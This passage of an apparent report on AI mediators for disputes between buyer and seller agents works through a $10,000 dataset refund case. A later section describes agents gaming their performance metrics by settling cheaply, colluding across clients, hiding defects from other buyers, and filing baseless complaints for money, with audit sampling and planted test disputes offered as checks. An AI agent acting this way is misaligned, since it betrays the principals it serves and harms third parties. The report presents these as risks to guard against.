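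The Quebec judgment doesn't settle whether a court would enforce a ruling like that. Parties who knowingly choose a program can't complain that a human didn't decide. But the court also listed objections that would apply even then, including hidden bias and an inability to exercise discretion. A marketplace that holds the money needs a court's help less, which benefits the winner and means the loser has to start any lawsuit.

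### The refund dispute, step by step

Suppose the marketplace offers a mediator that meets these requirements for the dispute over the $10,000 dataset. Both principals receive a one-page notice that names the operator and the model's developer and sets a flat $40 fee, which they share. The seller could refuse mediation at this point, for instance because the same developer built the buyer's agent. The buyer would still have its card protection and the courts.

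Next, each agent shows what it is authorized to do. If the seller's agent had permission to sell only older datasets, the mediator pauses until the seller decides whether to honor the deal.

The mediator then establishes the facts, using the fingerprint in the payment record to confirm that the listing said "cleaned" and gave no error rate. A checking service that both sides accepted beforehand draws 1,000 labels at random and finds 118 wrong. That puts the true error rate between about 10 and 14 per cent, so the buyer's figure of 12 per cent was fair. Had the service found only 20 wrong labels, the buyer might have dropped the claim.

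In the private sessions, the mediator asks each agent what would solve the problem besides money. The buyer's agent doesn't know whether corrected labels would help, so it asks the team that uses the photographs. The team replies that corrected labels would be as good as new ones if they arrive within a week. If nobody had replied by the deadline, the mediator could have worked only on the refund, and the parties would have missed the best trade available.

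Each agent now reports its limits to the program that combines them. If corrected labels are included, the buyer would accept a refund of as little as $1,000 and the seller would pay up to $5,500. The program recommends the midpoint, $3,250, which leaves each side $2,250 better off than no deal. A $5,000 refund without the labels would have left each only $1,000 better off.

Those figures assume honest reports. If the operator used a rule like Myerson's to remove the reason to lie, the program might sometimes have to end the talks even though a deal was possible.

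If the terms fall within both agents' authority, the agents can accept them at once. Otherwise the terms go to the principals, who may refuse them or not answer. The buyer's finance department might also reject the terms because its budget counts refunds but not labels.

After a settlement, the seller still has to deliver what it promised. The seller could deposit $3,000 with the marketplace, which returns the money if a new sample shows no more than 2 per cent errors and pays it to the buyer if not. The buyer gets $6,250 in value either way. Failing would cost the seller $6,250 in total, more than it was ever willing to pay, while the corrections cost only $500. If the new sample shows 2.1 per cent errors, the parties may need the mediator again.

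### When the arrangement itself goes wrong

All of this can work as designed and still produce bad settlements, because an agent might put its own score over its principal's interests. If a company rates its purchasing agent by how many disputes it closes in a day, the agent has reason to accept $4,100 in the first round. No limit would stop it, because the settlement is within its authority.

A company with 5,000 settlements a month can't read them all, but it can read 100 chosen at random. If the agent gave away too much in 5 per cent of cases, the chance that the sample includes none of them is less than 1 per cent. The reader would still have to recognise a poor settlement, which is difficult without knowing what the seller would have paid. Planted disputes with known limits would help with this too.

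The risk grows when one firm runs agents for many principals. The firm could accept a low settlement on one buyer's claim in exchange for a generous refund to another buyer, perhaps a more valuable client. Each settlement would look ordinary by itself. Abba Baba reports a similar worry about an earlier version of its system, in which five randomly chosen agents voted on each dispute. The company removed the voting because assembling the voters took 48 hours and the process gave them opportunities to collude.

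A settlement can also benefit both parties at other people's expense. Suppose the seller has sold the same faulty dataset to 20 other buyers, each of whom will lose $3,000 from the wrong labels. The seller gains a great deal if the complaining buyer promises to stay silent, and the buyer loses nothing by promising, so a mediator that looks for trade-offs will soon find this one. The deal increases the two parties' joint gains but leaves the other buyers with $60,000 in losses.

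Mediation needs confidentiality, but confidentiality also makes it easier for a seller to hide a defect from other buyers. One compromise would keep the refund and each side's limits secret but send the measured error rate to the marketplace, which could warn the other buyers. The mediator's operator would also have to forbid settlement clauses that hide a defect. Sellers would then have a reason to prefer a competing mediator without that rule, so the marketplace should probably impose it on all mediators.

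Cheap mediation may also create disputes. Suppose an agent files a baseless complaint about each of its 10,000 purchases, at 10 cents per complaint. If sellers pay $5 to settle one complaint in five, the agent collects $10,000 and keeps $9,000 after costs. An agent rewarded for recovering money could learn to do this without being told to.

A filing fee of more than 90 cents would make the scheme unprofitable, but it would also deter a buyer with a faulty item worth 80 cents, much as the costs of complaining deterred honest agents in Ng and Shen's simulated market. A refundable deposit targets false claims better. With a $2 deposit that the agent loses whenever a check finds no defect, the same scheme would lose 70 cents per complaint, while buyers with real defects would get their deposits back. Who keeps the deposit has to depend on the result of the check, because a mediator that made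 that decision would be ruling on the merits.

For the smallest purchases, it may be better not to mediate. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, the draft's section on dispute systems, recommends checking delivery against the promise before or around payment when sales are frequent and small, because resolving disputes afterwards costs too much. In the $100 version of the refund dispute, a settlement creates at most $40 in joint gains, and half an hour of a person's time could cost that much. A program that tests 200 labels before releasing the payment would prevent many of these disputes, but it couldn't help with a disagreement about what "cleaned" means unless the listing already stated an error rate.

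### Mediators on the market

AI mediators for people and companies are already on sale. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2* (2026) describes a platform where an AI called Adri mediates in writing at any hour, and the parties don't have to be online at the same time. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* explains that the founder wanted to help with common disputes where a mediator would cost more than the claim is worth. Adri first interviews each party in a private chat about what happened, which documents matter and what a resolution would look like. It does no legal analysis at this stage.

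This is close to the private interviews and eliciting that a mediator between agents would need, but Adri's parties are people. LawNext also notes that lawyers have been slow to adopt online dispute resolution for years, despite repeated predictions that this would change. Agents won't share lawyers' habits, but lawyers at the companies that write the agents' instructions may still slow adoption.

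The service that comes closest to mediation between agents is a platform that Resolution.inc (2026) announced on 4 December 2026. The company says businesses, customers and AI agents can use it to resolve disputes "through mutual agreement and mediation", but the launch is too recent for there to be any outcomes.

The IETF's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) proposed a common machine-readable format for disputes between agents, on the grounds that existing mediation and arbitration rules can't handle their number and speed. The draft was set to expire on 17 April 2026.

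A company choosing among these services would want to know how many disputes each has mediated, how many settled and whether the parties then did what they had promised. These figures do not appear to be public for Adri, and Resolution.inc cannot have any yet. Customers could ask for a contract that requires the service to share these figures and allows customers to plant test disputes.
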